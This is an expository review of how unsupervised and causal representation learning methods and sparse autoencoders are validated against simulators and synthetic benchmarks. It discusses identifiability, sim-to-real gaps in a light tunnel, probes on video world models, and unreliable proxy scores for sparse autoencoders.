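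Because the named factors are correlated here, a preference for independent latents rules out the renderer's list, whereas with independent factors it only failed to single that list out. Träuble and colleagues prove a version of this for models that assume independent latents, as most variational autoencoders do. Under some smoothness conditions, such a model can perfectly fit data with correlated factors only if its latents are entangled with respect to the true factors.

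They then tested it on rendered images. In one collection, they correlated an object's size with its azimuth (viewing angle) and trained 180 networks at each strength of correlation. They scored how hard it was to separate the two factors in the latents. The score rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 at the strongest, while the typical score for other pairs of factors stayed at 0.08 or 0.09. The effect was much smaller in two other collections, where scores rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

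At the strongest correlation, the network with the best overall disentanglement score had two latents that mixed size and azimuth. One followed the main direction of the correlation and the other ran across it, roughly like the sum and difference of the two factors. The network could still reconstruct combinations that never occurred in training, such as a large object at a small azimuth. It had kept the information about both factors but stored it along axes that didn't match either one.

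Labels for the two factors largely fixed the mismatch. With only 100 labelled images, a linear regression from the two mixed latents to the named factors reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often disentangled the factors perfectly, even when they were strongly correlated. In both cases the researchers supplied information about the renderer's list of factors that the correlated images lacked.

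Even with complete labels, independent latents can't represent correlated factors, as *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out. If one group of latents determines factor *z*₁, another determines factor *z*₂, and the groups are independent, then *z*₁ and *z*₂ must be independent too. The paper proposes making the groups conditionally independent instead, and reports that the resulting representations are more robust when the correlation changes.

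The sum and the difference are still a correct description of the training data, and a simpler one than the named factors. Träuble and colleagues prefer the named factors mainly because people want to use them for tasks such as predicting what happens when the correlation disappears, or changing one factor while holding the other fixed. A renderer can define the second task exactly, but that doesn't establish whether a network trained only to fit the images should be expected to learn the named factors.

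### Rival lists inside one renderer

Even a renderer doesn't determine which variables belong on the list. Suppose one renderer takes a disc's position as two offsets from the centre of the table, *x* and *y*, which are independent standard normal variables. Another takes the distance from the centre, *r*, and the angle, *θ*, between −180 and 180 degrees. Both draw the same images. The distance and the angle are also independent of each other, because the distance has the same distribution at every angle. We therefore can't use independence to choose between the lists.

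Suppose a network's latents are exactly *x* and *y*, and we score it with the mean correlation coefficient. This common measure pairs each latent with a different factor to get the highest average absolute correlation. The network scores 1 against the first list and 0.35 against the second, where the best pairing matches *y* with the angle, at a correlation of 0.69, and *x* with the distance, at 0. The drop is partly due to using a linear measure for an angle. But a more flexible score would still count these latents as mixed, because moving the disc diagonally away from the centre changes both latents and only one factor on the second list, the distance.

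Colours can also be described in more than one set of coordinates. Changing orange to blue changes two of the three red, green and blue levels, from (1, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5, 1). In hue, saturation and value, it changes only the hue, from 30 to 210 degrees. The designers of the MAPS renderer and the light tunnel could likewise have chosen other coordinates for the camera and the lamp without changing any of the pictures.

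Changing the list of variables also improved the Othello probes, when the labels became "mine" and "yours", and the edits in five-ray Rayworld, when the probe's target grouped positions by the rays a disc lights up. Researchers can therefore learn something about which variables a network uses by trying several lists on it, but not by scoring it only against the simulator's list.

The choice of metric also affects the result. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that metrics using the same list of factors sometimes differ on what counts as disentangled.

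### Information that can single out one list

These problems arise when a method is given only unlabelled images in no particular order. Extra information can often restore identifiability, which means that the data and stated assumptions determine the hidden variables up to harmless relabelling. That information has to rule out the rotated list.

Interventions can distinguish *z*₁ and *z*₂ from *u* and *v*. If only the near disc moves between two images, *z*₁ changes and *z*₂ doesn't, but both *u* and *v* change. A method that uses the fact that exactly one factor changed can therefore reject *u* and *v*. Several views of the same scene can also help, because a factor that affects only one camera's image must be separate from the factors that affect both cameras' images.

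Comparing successive frames can distinguish the two lists if the factors change at different rates. Suppose that from one frame to the next each position follows *z*<sub>*i*</sub>′ = *ρ*<sub>*i*</sub>*z*<sub>*i*</sub> + noise, with independent noise for each disc. The covariance between the next *u* and the present *v* is then (*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₂)/2. With *ρ*₁ = 0.9 and *ρ*₂ = 0.5 it is 0.2, whereas the covariance between the next *z*₁ and the present *z*₂ is 0. If both discs change at the same rate, both covariances are 0 and the two lists are again indistinguishable.

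Other methods compare data from several domains, such as different places or classes of object, in which the factors have different distributions. In *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) say that guaranteeing recovery of the factors this way typically requires at least 2*n* + 1 domains for *n* factors, which would be seventeen for the eight disc variables. They argue that this requirement may not be met in practice, and that sparsity, the assumption that each factor affects only some of the observed variables, may not hold either. They combine the two so that one can make up for gaps in the other.

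These do answer the impossibility theorem, but they require knowledge of how the data arose. An experimenter with a renderer knows that only one factor changed, because she changed it. With two frames of ordinary video, somebody has to judge whether only one factor changed. Even where the factors are known, such methods have done badly on photographs from the light tunnel.

### DSReg

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) applies sparsity to the rotation problem described above. It starts with a network that predicts a representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. Earlier work had shown that an ideal network of this kind recovers the world's factors up to an unknown rotation if the factors are independent standard normals that all change at the same rate, and the representation is also standard normal. The latents then contain all the information about the factors,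 but each latent may mix several of them.

DSReg chooses among the rotations using each latent's footprint, the set of observed variables it affects. If the two discs stay still and only their brightnesses vary, the near disc's brightness affects pixels 4 to 8 and the far disc's affects pixels 9 to 11, which makes eight dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent affects all eight pixels, which makes sixteen. The rotation with the smallest total recovers the two brightnesses. In practice, DSReg estimates how the observations change with the latents near many sample points and searches for the rotation that minimises the summed size of these effects. It doesn't use the true factors.

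The proof also assumes that no two factors have the same footprint, a condition called structural diversity, and that the effects of different factors on an observed variable do not cancel in a fixed combination.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on encoders trained from rendered images. The mean correlation coefficient rose from 0.625 to 0.958 on one set of scenes and from 0.591 to 0.961 on another. A linear map could read the factors from all the latents together as accurately as before, as expected for a rotation. In the first set, each factor controls the intensity of a different part of the image, and in the second, each object moves along its own lane, so the factors have distinct footprints in both. Zheng and colleagues say the clearest limitation is that they did not test the method beyond simulated or rendered data.

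They suggest that identical footprints might not occur in the real world, but a single soft-edged disc that can go anywhere in the picture seems to be a counterexample. Its horizontal and vertical positions both affect every pixel, so the sparsity count is the same for those two axes as for a pair of diagonal ones. The practical version of the method also uses the size of each effect, so it might still select one pair, but the theorem no longer guarantees that this pair is the right one.

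Some of DSReg's assumptions, such as structural diversity, can be checked without a reference. If the other assumptions hold, the proof implies that the latents with the smallest total have the same collection of footprints as the true factors, so a violation of structural diversity would appear as two latents with matching footprints. The paper also describes a test for cancellation that uses only the estimated effects. The assumption that the true factors are independent and normal is harder to check. Training pushes the representation towards a normal distribution however the true factors are distributed, so a normal representation is poor evidence that the factors are normal.

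The correlated discs show what can happen when that assumption fails. Suppose the two brightnesses, in standard units, have a correlation of 0.8. DSReg is restricted to uncorrelated latents, so it can't return both brightnesses. The pair with the smallest total, eleven, is the near disc's brightness and the part of the far disc's brightness that the near disc's doesn't predict, (*z*₂ − 0.8*z*₁)/0.6. These two latents have different footprints, so they pass that check. They would fail the cancellation test, because pixels 9 to 11 respond to both latents in the fixed ratio 0.8 to 0.6, but the failure wouldn't identify the correlation as the cause.

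DSReg doesn't need a list of factors, but it does need a suitable way of dividing the observations into variables. A factor's footprint is the set of observed variables it affects. If one replaces the pixels with random mixtures of pixels, the method fails because every factor then affects nearly every mixture.

### Recovering parts of the list

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what can still be recovered when the usual assumptions are too strong. They note that researchers can rarely verify these assumptions in practice, and that most guarantees fail under even mild violations. The question also applies to sparse autoencoders, which combine dictionary entries linearly, although the process they are meant to describe may not be linear.

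The method compares which factors affect different groups of observed variables. Suppose a lamp lights the two discs and the bare table, and only the lamp's strength and each disc's brightness vary. Each disc's pixels then depend on the lamp's strength and that disc's own brightness. Under the theorem, the lamp's strength can be separated from the two brightnesses, and the brightnesses can be separated from each other. If the near disc also had a stripe pattern of varying contrast, its contrast and brightness would affect the same pixels and could remain mixed, but they would still be separate from the lamp's strength. With enough variety in which factors affect which pixels, every factor can be recovered in theory.

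This claim is weaker than full disentanglement, but it holds in more situations because it doesn't require independent factors, several domains or interventions. The main assumption is that the rendering function is smooth and never maps two different sets of factors to the same observation. The twelve-pixel row from the beginning violates this assumption, since two distant discs of different sizes can give the same row. No one could detect this from the rows alone, without looking up the radius.

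## Do methods that work on rendered images work on real ones?

The guarantees behind methods such as DSReg hold only if images depend on the factors in the way the proofs assume. Researchers can write a renderer that satisfies those assumptions, but they can't make a camera's images satisfy them. A method has a sim-to-real gap if it works on simulated data but performs worse on data from physical sensors.

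Measuring this gap requires photographs with known factors and simulated images of the same scenes. MPI3D, a robotic-arm dataset from 2019, was an early attempt to provide both. Networks trained on its rendered images transferred poorly to its photographs, although the rendered images did help in choosing a method and its settings. But MPI3D contains every combination of its seven factors, so the factors are independent. Testing methods meant for factors that influence one another requires a system in which the experimenter can create that influence.

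### Three methods in the light tunnel

Gamella and colleagues used the light tunnel to test three methods for causal representation learning, which tries to recover both the hidden factors behind a set of observations and the causal relations among them. The factors were the tunnel's five inputs, which set the lamp's colour and the angles of the two filters. For two of the methods, the researchers drew the inputs from a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which some inputs influence others. Because the researchers invented these relations, the experiment tests only the methods' assumptions about how factors produce images, not their assumptions about causal relations in the world.

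The photographs contain the information needed to predict the inputs. Light reflecting off the filter frames forms a halo at the edge of the picture, which reveals each filter's position. The researchers trained a small network on 5,000 labelled photographs and tested it on 500 others. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.976, meaning they accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the inputs.

They also built a simulator that takes the same five inputs. A small neural network, trained on separate data, generates the images, and physical formulas give the readings of the tunnel's other sensors. Unlike the real tunnel, the simulator always produces the same output for the same inputs. The researchers first checked their code on synthetic data like that in the original papers, then ran each method on both the real tunnel and the simulator.

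### The contrastive method

The contrastive method compares 10,000 images from each of six environments. In the first, the five inputs follow the linear model. In each of the others, the experimenter shifts the average value of one input. The method then searches for five latents, and a graph of causal arrows between them, that would explain the differences between environments. The tested version assumes that a given set of factors always produces the same image.

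One measure of success was the mean correlation coefficient, the average strength of correlation between factors and latents under the best pairing. The other, the structural Hamming distance, counts errors in the graph. A missing or invented arrow counts as one error, and a reversed arrow as two. The method gives each possible arrow a strength, so the researchers had to decide how many arrows to keep. They kept as many as the true graph has, which they could do only because they knew that graph. A wrong arrow therefore takes the place of every true arrow the method misses, so the distance is always twice the number of true arrows missed.

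On simulated images, the contrastive method scored a mean correlation of 0.891 and made 2.0 graph errors, so it missed one arrow in every run. On photographs, the correlation fell to 0.285 and the errors rose to 7.6, or nearly four missed arrows on average. The five runs on photographs differed only in their random starting points but produced very different graphs.

Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the process that produces the images. The filters change the relative strength of the lamp's flicker and the sensors' noise, so these disturbances don't simply add to a fixed image. The method has to detect the effect of each intervention on the latents, and noise could hide that effect.

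This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate noise, because the simulated images also lack any detail of the photographs that the small drawing network failed to learn. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images, or averaging many photographs taken at the same settings, would test the explanation more directly. In early experiments, the method also failed whenever the noise terms in the model of the inputs had a nonzero average.

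### Failures that began in the simulator

The multiview method trains a separate encoder for each of several kinds of measurement of the same system, and the encoders are meant to keep the factors that the measurements share. Photographs from the tunnel depend on all five inputs, which are the lamp's three colour levels and the angles of two filters. The lamp's current and the readings of the light sensors in front of the filters depend only on the colour levels. Two other sensors each measure the angle of one filter. Comparing photographs with the current and light readings should therefore recover the colour levels, and comparing them with an angle sensor's readings should recover that filter's angle.

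The method recovered the colours, even though different colour settings can produce similar lamp readings, which violates one of its assumptions. It failed on the angles, which seem easier because the angle sensors measure them almost directly. The encoders for those sensors worked, but the encoder for photographs did not recover the angles. That same encoder achieved an *R*² of 0.993 on the angles when trained with labels, so its architecture was not the obstacle. The results on simulated images were not noticeably better.

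The third method, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of images. At each step, the inputs change according to a fixed rule, and usually the experimenter also resets one of them to a random value. CITRIS receives a record of which input was reset and divides its latents into groups, one for each input. If it succeeds, each group predicts its own input with an *R*² near 1 and the other inputs with an *R*² near 0. On photographs, the average *R*² for a group's own input was 0.092, and the highest for a wrong pairing was 0.620. The values on simulated images were almost the same, at 0.120 and 0.636.

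The original CITRIS work chose among trained networks using a score that requires the true factors. Gamella and colleagues left out that step because they considered it unrealistic. They also checked results at intermediate points in training and found no sign that leaving it out explained the failure.

The methods failed in two different ways. The contrastive method did well on the simulator and badly on photographs, which is a sim-to-real gap. The multiview method and CITRIS had worked on simulated images in earlier papers, but both largely failed on this new simulator. Gamella and colleagues describe this as a reproducibility problem. The cause might be assumptions that the tunnel violates, training that failed to find a good solution, or both. Without the simulator, all three failures would have looked like evidence that real images are too difficult. A success would also have been limited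 evidence, because the tunnel is much simpler than most settings where people would want to use these methods.

### What more realistic rendering changes

One response to a sim-to-real gap is to make simulated images more like photographs. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) contains 24 scenes built with rendering engines such as Blender and Unreal Engine 4. The scenes show people in furnished rooms, physical processes such as a ball rolling up a slope, robots handling objects, and traffic. A scene typically has between three and about a hundred causal variables, and researchers can change how these variables depend on one another to match a method's assumptions. Chen and colleagues tested representative methods and found them hard to apply, particularly to visually complex images.

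CausalVerse can show how visual complexity affects a method, because the renderer still supplies the true variables and graph, but it can't show the effect of a physical sensor. The light tunnel can show the effect of a sensor but not of visual complexity, since its pictures are simple enough for a small network to imitate. The contrastive method's failure there suggests that a real camera can cause problems for a method even when the images look simple.

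More realistic rendering made little difference in a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *ENACT*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave these models shuffled records of a robot doing household tasks in a simulator. In the forward task, the model sees the first image and the actions in order, and has to put the later images in order. In the inverse task, it sees the images in order and has to put the actions in order.

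To test the effect of realism, Wang and colleagues rendered the same kinds of scene in four ways. The baseline used ray tracing, which follows simulated rays of light. One alternative removed effects such as reflections, another used a more accurate method of tracing light, and a third passed the images through an image generator to make them look like photographs. They tested GPT-5 mini on 50 questions per task at each of three sequence lengths. None of the alternatives gave significantly different results from the baseline (all *p* ≥ 0.2). A test of this size could easily miss small effects, but it would probably detect larger ones, because the same set-up detected a fall of 13 percentage points in the forward task when they raised the camera by half a metre.

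They also filmed a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace, and made 960 questions from the footage. This table gives the percentage of neighbouring steps that another model, InternVL3.5-241B, put in the right order:

| Images in sequence | Forward, simulated | Forward, filmed | Inverse, simulated | Inverse, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 88.3 |
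| 6 | 45.9 | 49.0 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| 8 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 30.6 | 26.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no significant sim-to-real gap. The main patterns carry over to film, where accuracy also falls as sequences get longer and the inverse task is also easier than the forward one. The model did better on film at most lengths, by up to 18 points, but the three filmed scenes are not copies of the simulated ones and may simply have been easier.

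The correct answers also came from different sources: in the simulator, a program determines from the recorded positions and contacts which objects are open, held or on top of others, while people annotated each selected frame of the filmed scenes by hand. Both tests compare the model's answers with the correct order, and neither checks a claim about the model's activations. The results therefore can't show whether an interpretation that works in a simulator would also work on film.

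### Looking for physics in models trained on real video

Some interpretability researchers look for physical variables inside networks already trained on real video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studies V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both models learn by filling in missing parts of videos, but V-JEPA 2 predicts a representation of the missing parts, while VideoMAE-v2 predicts their pixels.

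Joseph and colleagues used a renderer as their reference for motion. With the simulator Kubric, they made 392 short videos of a ball moving across a plain floor in one of eight directions and at one of seven speeds. To study physical plausibility, they used IntPhys, a benchmark of rendered videos in matched pairs. One video in each pair is physically possible, and the other shows something impossible, such as an object vanishing, changing shape or jumping off its path.

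Linear probes on V-JEPA 2 could barely distinguish possible from impossible videos in the early layers. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%. The ball's direction also became easy to read at this depth, but its speed was readable from the earliest layers. Speed and direction therefore seem to describe how these networks represent motion better than horizontal and vertical velocity do, although the simulator could use either pair.

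A program that simulates physics would typically use an object's direction of motion to work out whether its path is possible. Joseph and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the activation directions that their probes used for the two tasks. The overlap was 7 to 13%, about what one would expect by chance. They take this as evidence that the networks don't reuse a compact set of physical variables across tasks. But the Rayworld edits showed that a probe can read a variable along directions that have little effect on the output, so the networks might still reuse direction of motion in some form that these probes missed.

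They also tried to change the ball's direction by editing activations. Changing one probe direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees, but changing all the probe directions they had found at one layer reduced it to less than half a degree. They measured the error by decoding the ball's direction from the edited activations, which is a weaker test than the Edit Index, which checks the network's output.

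Another intervention gives better evidence of what the network relies on. When the researchers blocked attention to nearby moments in the layers around the transition, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, close to chance, while accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%.

The evidence for transfer to less controlled scenes is limited. On CLEVRER, a collection of rendered videos with several moving objects, direction became readable at a similar depth. But the plotted *R*² values for the objects' velocities stay below about 0.35, compared with 0.97 for the best reading of the single ball's direction. Some of this drop may occur because the probes have to pick one object out of several. Joseph and colleagues warn that the ball videos may not reflect how the networks represent motion in natural video. The networks learned from real footage, but every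 test of a specific physical quantity used a simulator.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, asked similar questions about three video diffusion models, which generate a video by gradually transforming random noise. If *Z*<sub>*t*</sub> is the model's working version of the video at stage *t*, from noise at *t* = 0 to a finished video at *t* = 1, the model computes a velocity *v* and follows

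d*Z*<sub>*t*</sub>/d*t* = *v*(*Z*<sub>*t*</sub>, *t*).

To study how a model represents an existing video, the researchers start with the video and take small steps backwards, subtracting the velocity at each step. They then train linear probes on the activations along the way. This procedure has to be precise. With 20 steps instead of 100, probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, even though the model could still reconstruct the video with only a mild loss of quality.

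The reference for plausibility was again labels for possible and impossible videos. Averaged over IntPhys and another benchmark, InfLevel, probes on the model WAN-1.3B were 81.27% accurate, compared with 71.36% for probes on one version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed videos that the diffusion models take as input did no better than chance, so the models had made plausibility easier to read. For position and velocity, the reference was a two-dimensional simulator that launches a ball. Probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity with an *R*² of at least 0.88.

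IntPhys videos are rendered. Esmati and colleagues call them "real videos", apparently to distinguish existing videos from ones the model generated. When they applied the same procedure to IntPhys 2, which is also synthetic but has photorealistic scenes and moving cameras, every model's accuracy fell to between roughly 55% and 68%, and WAN-1.3B was no longer the best diffusion model. This is another result that weakened when researchers moved from one simulator to another.

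Video models' scores on other tests vary just as much. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that a version of V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs but only 62% of InfLevel pairs. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on a third benchmark, GRASP, where guessing would give 50%.

Some of the variation comes from the probes. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 41% on IntPhys 2, while a probe that can weigh different moments in the video scored 78%. The scores in that comparison are all multiples of 1/51, which suggests a very small test set. Still, a low score with a linear probe doesn't show that a network fails to encode the physics.

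A high probe score doesn't show that the network learned any physics either. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) compares a network trained on simulated fluids with several controls. One was trained on invented motion that doesn't follow the laws of fluids, and another was never given frames in sequence. Probes could read fluid quantities from both at least as well as from the main network. The accurate readings of the launched ball's position and velocity might also have been possible without learned physics. One could test whether a reading transfers to real video by filming rolling balls, measuring their motion separately, and applying the probes trained on rendered balls without adjusting them.

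### A limit that cameras share

*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) is a more encouraging case. It studies networks that learn by predicting a representation of the next frame. A renderer draws each frame at a single instant, so a frame can show where the two discs are but not how fast they are moving. The target the network learns to predict therefore contains no information about the discs' velocities at that instant, however the network represents the frame. The paper confirms this weakness in published networks and proposes representing position and motion separately. This remedy also worked on footage of real robots, where it had its largest advantage.

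This argument relies on only one assumption about how images form, and a camera nearly satisfies it. The match isn't exact because the shutter stays open for a short time, so a fast object leaves a blur that carries some information about its speed. The contrastive method needed the much stronger assumption that identical settings always give identical images, which the light tunnel violated in every photograph.

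## How does a method come to fit the benchmark that validates it?

A method can come to fit its benchmark when researchers use the true labels to choose its settings or the best of several trained networks, as in CITRIS. This can also happen when they test the method on data from a generator that shares its assumptions, or use a score that counts only the generator's own variables as correct. Each of these choices can raise the method's score without making it more useful to someone who has no labels.

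All three occur with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers mostly apply to language models, where nobody knows the true features. Several of the benchmarks below therefore use synthetic activations, whose features are known. A program chooses some features, adds their directions and gives the SAE the resulting list of numbers. The program is a reference model, as a renderer is, but the numbers don't come from an image or a trained network.

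### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

SAEs rest on the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A network can represent more features than it has activations if the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. An SAE turns the activations *x* into a long list *z* of mostly zero entries and reconstructs them as *x̂* = Σ *z*<sub>*j*</sub>*d*<sub>*j*</sub> + *b*, where the *d*<sub>*j*</sub> are the directions in its learned dictionary and *b* is an offset. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

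‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the sizes of the entries, which favours using few of them, and *λ* sets its weight. Other versions control the number of active entries more directly. TopK keeps the *k* largest for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka requires the early parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own.

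Neither term in the objective refers to the true features, and the objective can favour the wrong ones. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always occur together, each with strength 1. A dictionary with an entry for each feature reconstructs the activations perfectly, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them also reconstructs the activations perfectly, but with a penalty of only √2, about 1.41.

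### Settings copied from the true answer

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 features, each with a random direction. The features occur independently, and on average 20 are active at once. In one version of the data, all features are equally common. In the other, which is closer to what researchers see in practice, the most common features are active about 6% of the time and the rarest about three times in a million.

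The researchers trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active entries. Both numbers came from the generator. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. To measure recovery, they found the dictionary entry closest in direction to each true feature.

When the features had unequal frequencies, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When the frequencies were equal, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary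 entry.

The unequal frequencies partly explain how an SAE can reconstruct so well with so few features. Given the range of frequencies in the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations. But three architectures also reconstructed well when every feature was equally common, so frequency can't be the only reason. Another is that the space has thousands of directions but only 100 dimensions, so many different combinations of directions come close to the same activations.

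The SAEs had the right size and sparsity, so wrong values for these two settings can't explain the failures. A success would have been harder to interpret, since nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once. A user without labels has to choose these settings some other way. Here, reconstruction, the obvious guide, was no better for a dictionary with 43% of the features than for one with 7%. Locatello and colleagues had a similar problem with label-free measures of disentanglement.

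The user could instead train several SAEs from different random starting points and keep the settings that give the most consistent dictionaries. Earlier work found that only about 30% of features recur across such runs. Consistency is useful evidence but not sufficient, because every run might merge the same two features if they always occur together. Reporting results over the whole range of plausible settings would also help, because the conclusion then wouldn't depend on guessing the right one.

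### A generator that shares the method's assumptions

Every activation in this synthetic data is a sparse sum of fixed directions, which is the form an SAE assumes. TopK's 99.9% result shows that TopK can recover features when activations have that form, but it doesn't show that a language model's activations do.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) keeps the fixed directions but makes other parts of the data more realistic. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies. For example, a "golden retriever" feature might be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" might never be active together. The SAEs have only 4,096 entries, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer entries than the model has features.

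The benchmark measures quality in two ways. One pairs dictionary entries with different true features and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. The other, F1, treats each entry as a detector for its closest feature and combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. Even the best SAE at detection, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of only about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with labels on the most common features.

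Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the clearest conflict between reconstruction and quality. They had the best reconstruction of the five architectures in the main comparison but scored poorly on both measures of quality. These SAEs choose their entries one at a time, finding the direction that best fits the activations, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the process on what is left.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap more, so an active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of many inactive ones. This superposition noise made reconstruction worse for every architecture except Matching Pursuit, whose reconstruction improved while its quality scores fell. A user who saw only the reconstruction error would have thought Matching Pursuit was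 doing better. The researchers conclude that it uses the accidental overlaps to fit whatever is left of the activations, whether or not the features it selects are active.

Without labels, we can't check directly whether a language model resembles the generator, but we can check whether a conclusion still holds when the generator changes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, frequencies, strengths and hierarchy of the features. Matryoshka generally stayed ahead on quality and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction. This is better evidence than a result from a single generator, although every variation kept the assumption that features are fixed directions.

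They also point out that the same pattern appears in SAEs trained on language models, where Matryoshka scores well despite poor reconstruction. But those scores come from indirect measures of quality, which may be unreliable.

### Synthetic tests as a lower bound

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their benchmark as a lower-bound test. They argue that if an SAE fails on data built to satisfy its central assumption, there is little hope for it on real language models. Korznikov and colleagues reason similarly about their own data, and say that a more realistic setting would only be harder.

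This defence justifies learning only from failures. It also requires the synthetic data to be easier than real activations in every respect that matters, which is hard to establish. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the amount of superposition. They estimate that their directions overlap about as much as those of a two-billion-parameter language model would if it represented a billion features. If real models have fewer features, the benchmark may be too hard in this respect. Added complexity also doesn't always make recovery harder. When they made the strength of each feature more variable, the match between directions improved for every architecture, although F1 fell.

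They also conclude that the bottleneck is the architectures and their training, not the assumption that features are directions. The experiments support the claim about architectures and training, but they were designed so that the assumption was true, so they can't show whether it holds for language models.

### Scores that count only the generator's features

Both measures of quality in SynthSAEBench treat the generator's list of features as the only correct one. If two features on that list always occur together, a single entry that merges them describes the data perfectly, but its cosine similarity with each is only 0.71. This penalty is reasonable if the aim is to recover the features the program used. With a real model, there is no such list to check whether one feature or two would be correct.

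Researchers therefore use proxy scores, which try to measure the quality of an SAE without the true features. The standard collection is SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of its scores and tested versions of three on synthetic data, where he could compare them with the truth:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from a few SAE entries.
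- Targeted probe perturbation removes the entries most important to a classifier for one category, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms that classifier more than those for related categories.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, trained for instance on data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when one removes the entries associated with gender.

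Chanin trained 35 SAEs and ranked them by each proxy score and by how well their directions matched the true features. The table gives the correlation between each proxy ranking and the true-feature ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Each setting is the number of entries that the probe uses or the test removes. The control rows use rarer features that the SAEs were not expected to learn, so the correlation there should be low.

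| Proxy score and settings | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, control | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, control | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks SAE quality fairly well. Targeted probe perturbation doesn't track it well at the usual setting of 10, and at every setting it tracks quality better on the features it should ignore. Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable at 10, but at that setting it ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At 500, it tends to rank better SAEs lower. On real activations, the targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal scores also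 fell during training at the highest setting, as if training made the SAEs worse.

These comparisons still depend on the generator's list, though Chanin partly allows for concepts that don't match a single feature. His example is the letter L, which a model might represent with separate features for upper and lower case. Some of his probing tasks therefore target combinations of features, and sparse probing tracked quality on those tasks too.

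Even sparse probing is poor at detecting small differences. With 16 entries, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On a language model, Chanin compared four variants of Matryoshka, each trained from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable quality score was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

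Chanin couldn't test two other popular scores against ground truth, because synthetic features have no meaning in words. One is automated interpretation, in which one language model describes an SAE entry from examples and another uses the description to predict where the entry is active. The other, RAVEL, tests whether swapping entries can change one fact a model states, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris.

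### Random dictionaries on real activations

Even without the true features, one can check whether a proxy score distinguishes a learned dictionary from a largely random one. Korznikov and colleagues did this with activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions. A frozen decoder keeps random dictionary directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding which entries to activate. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

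| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

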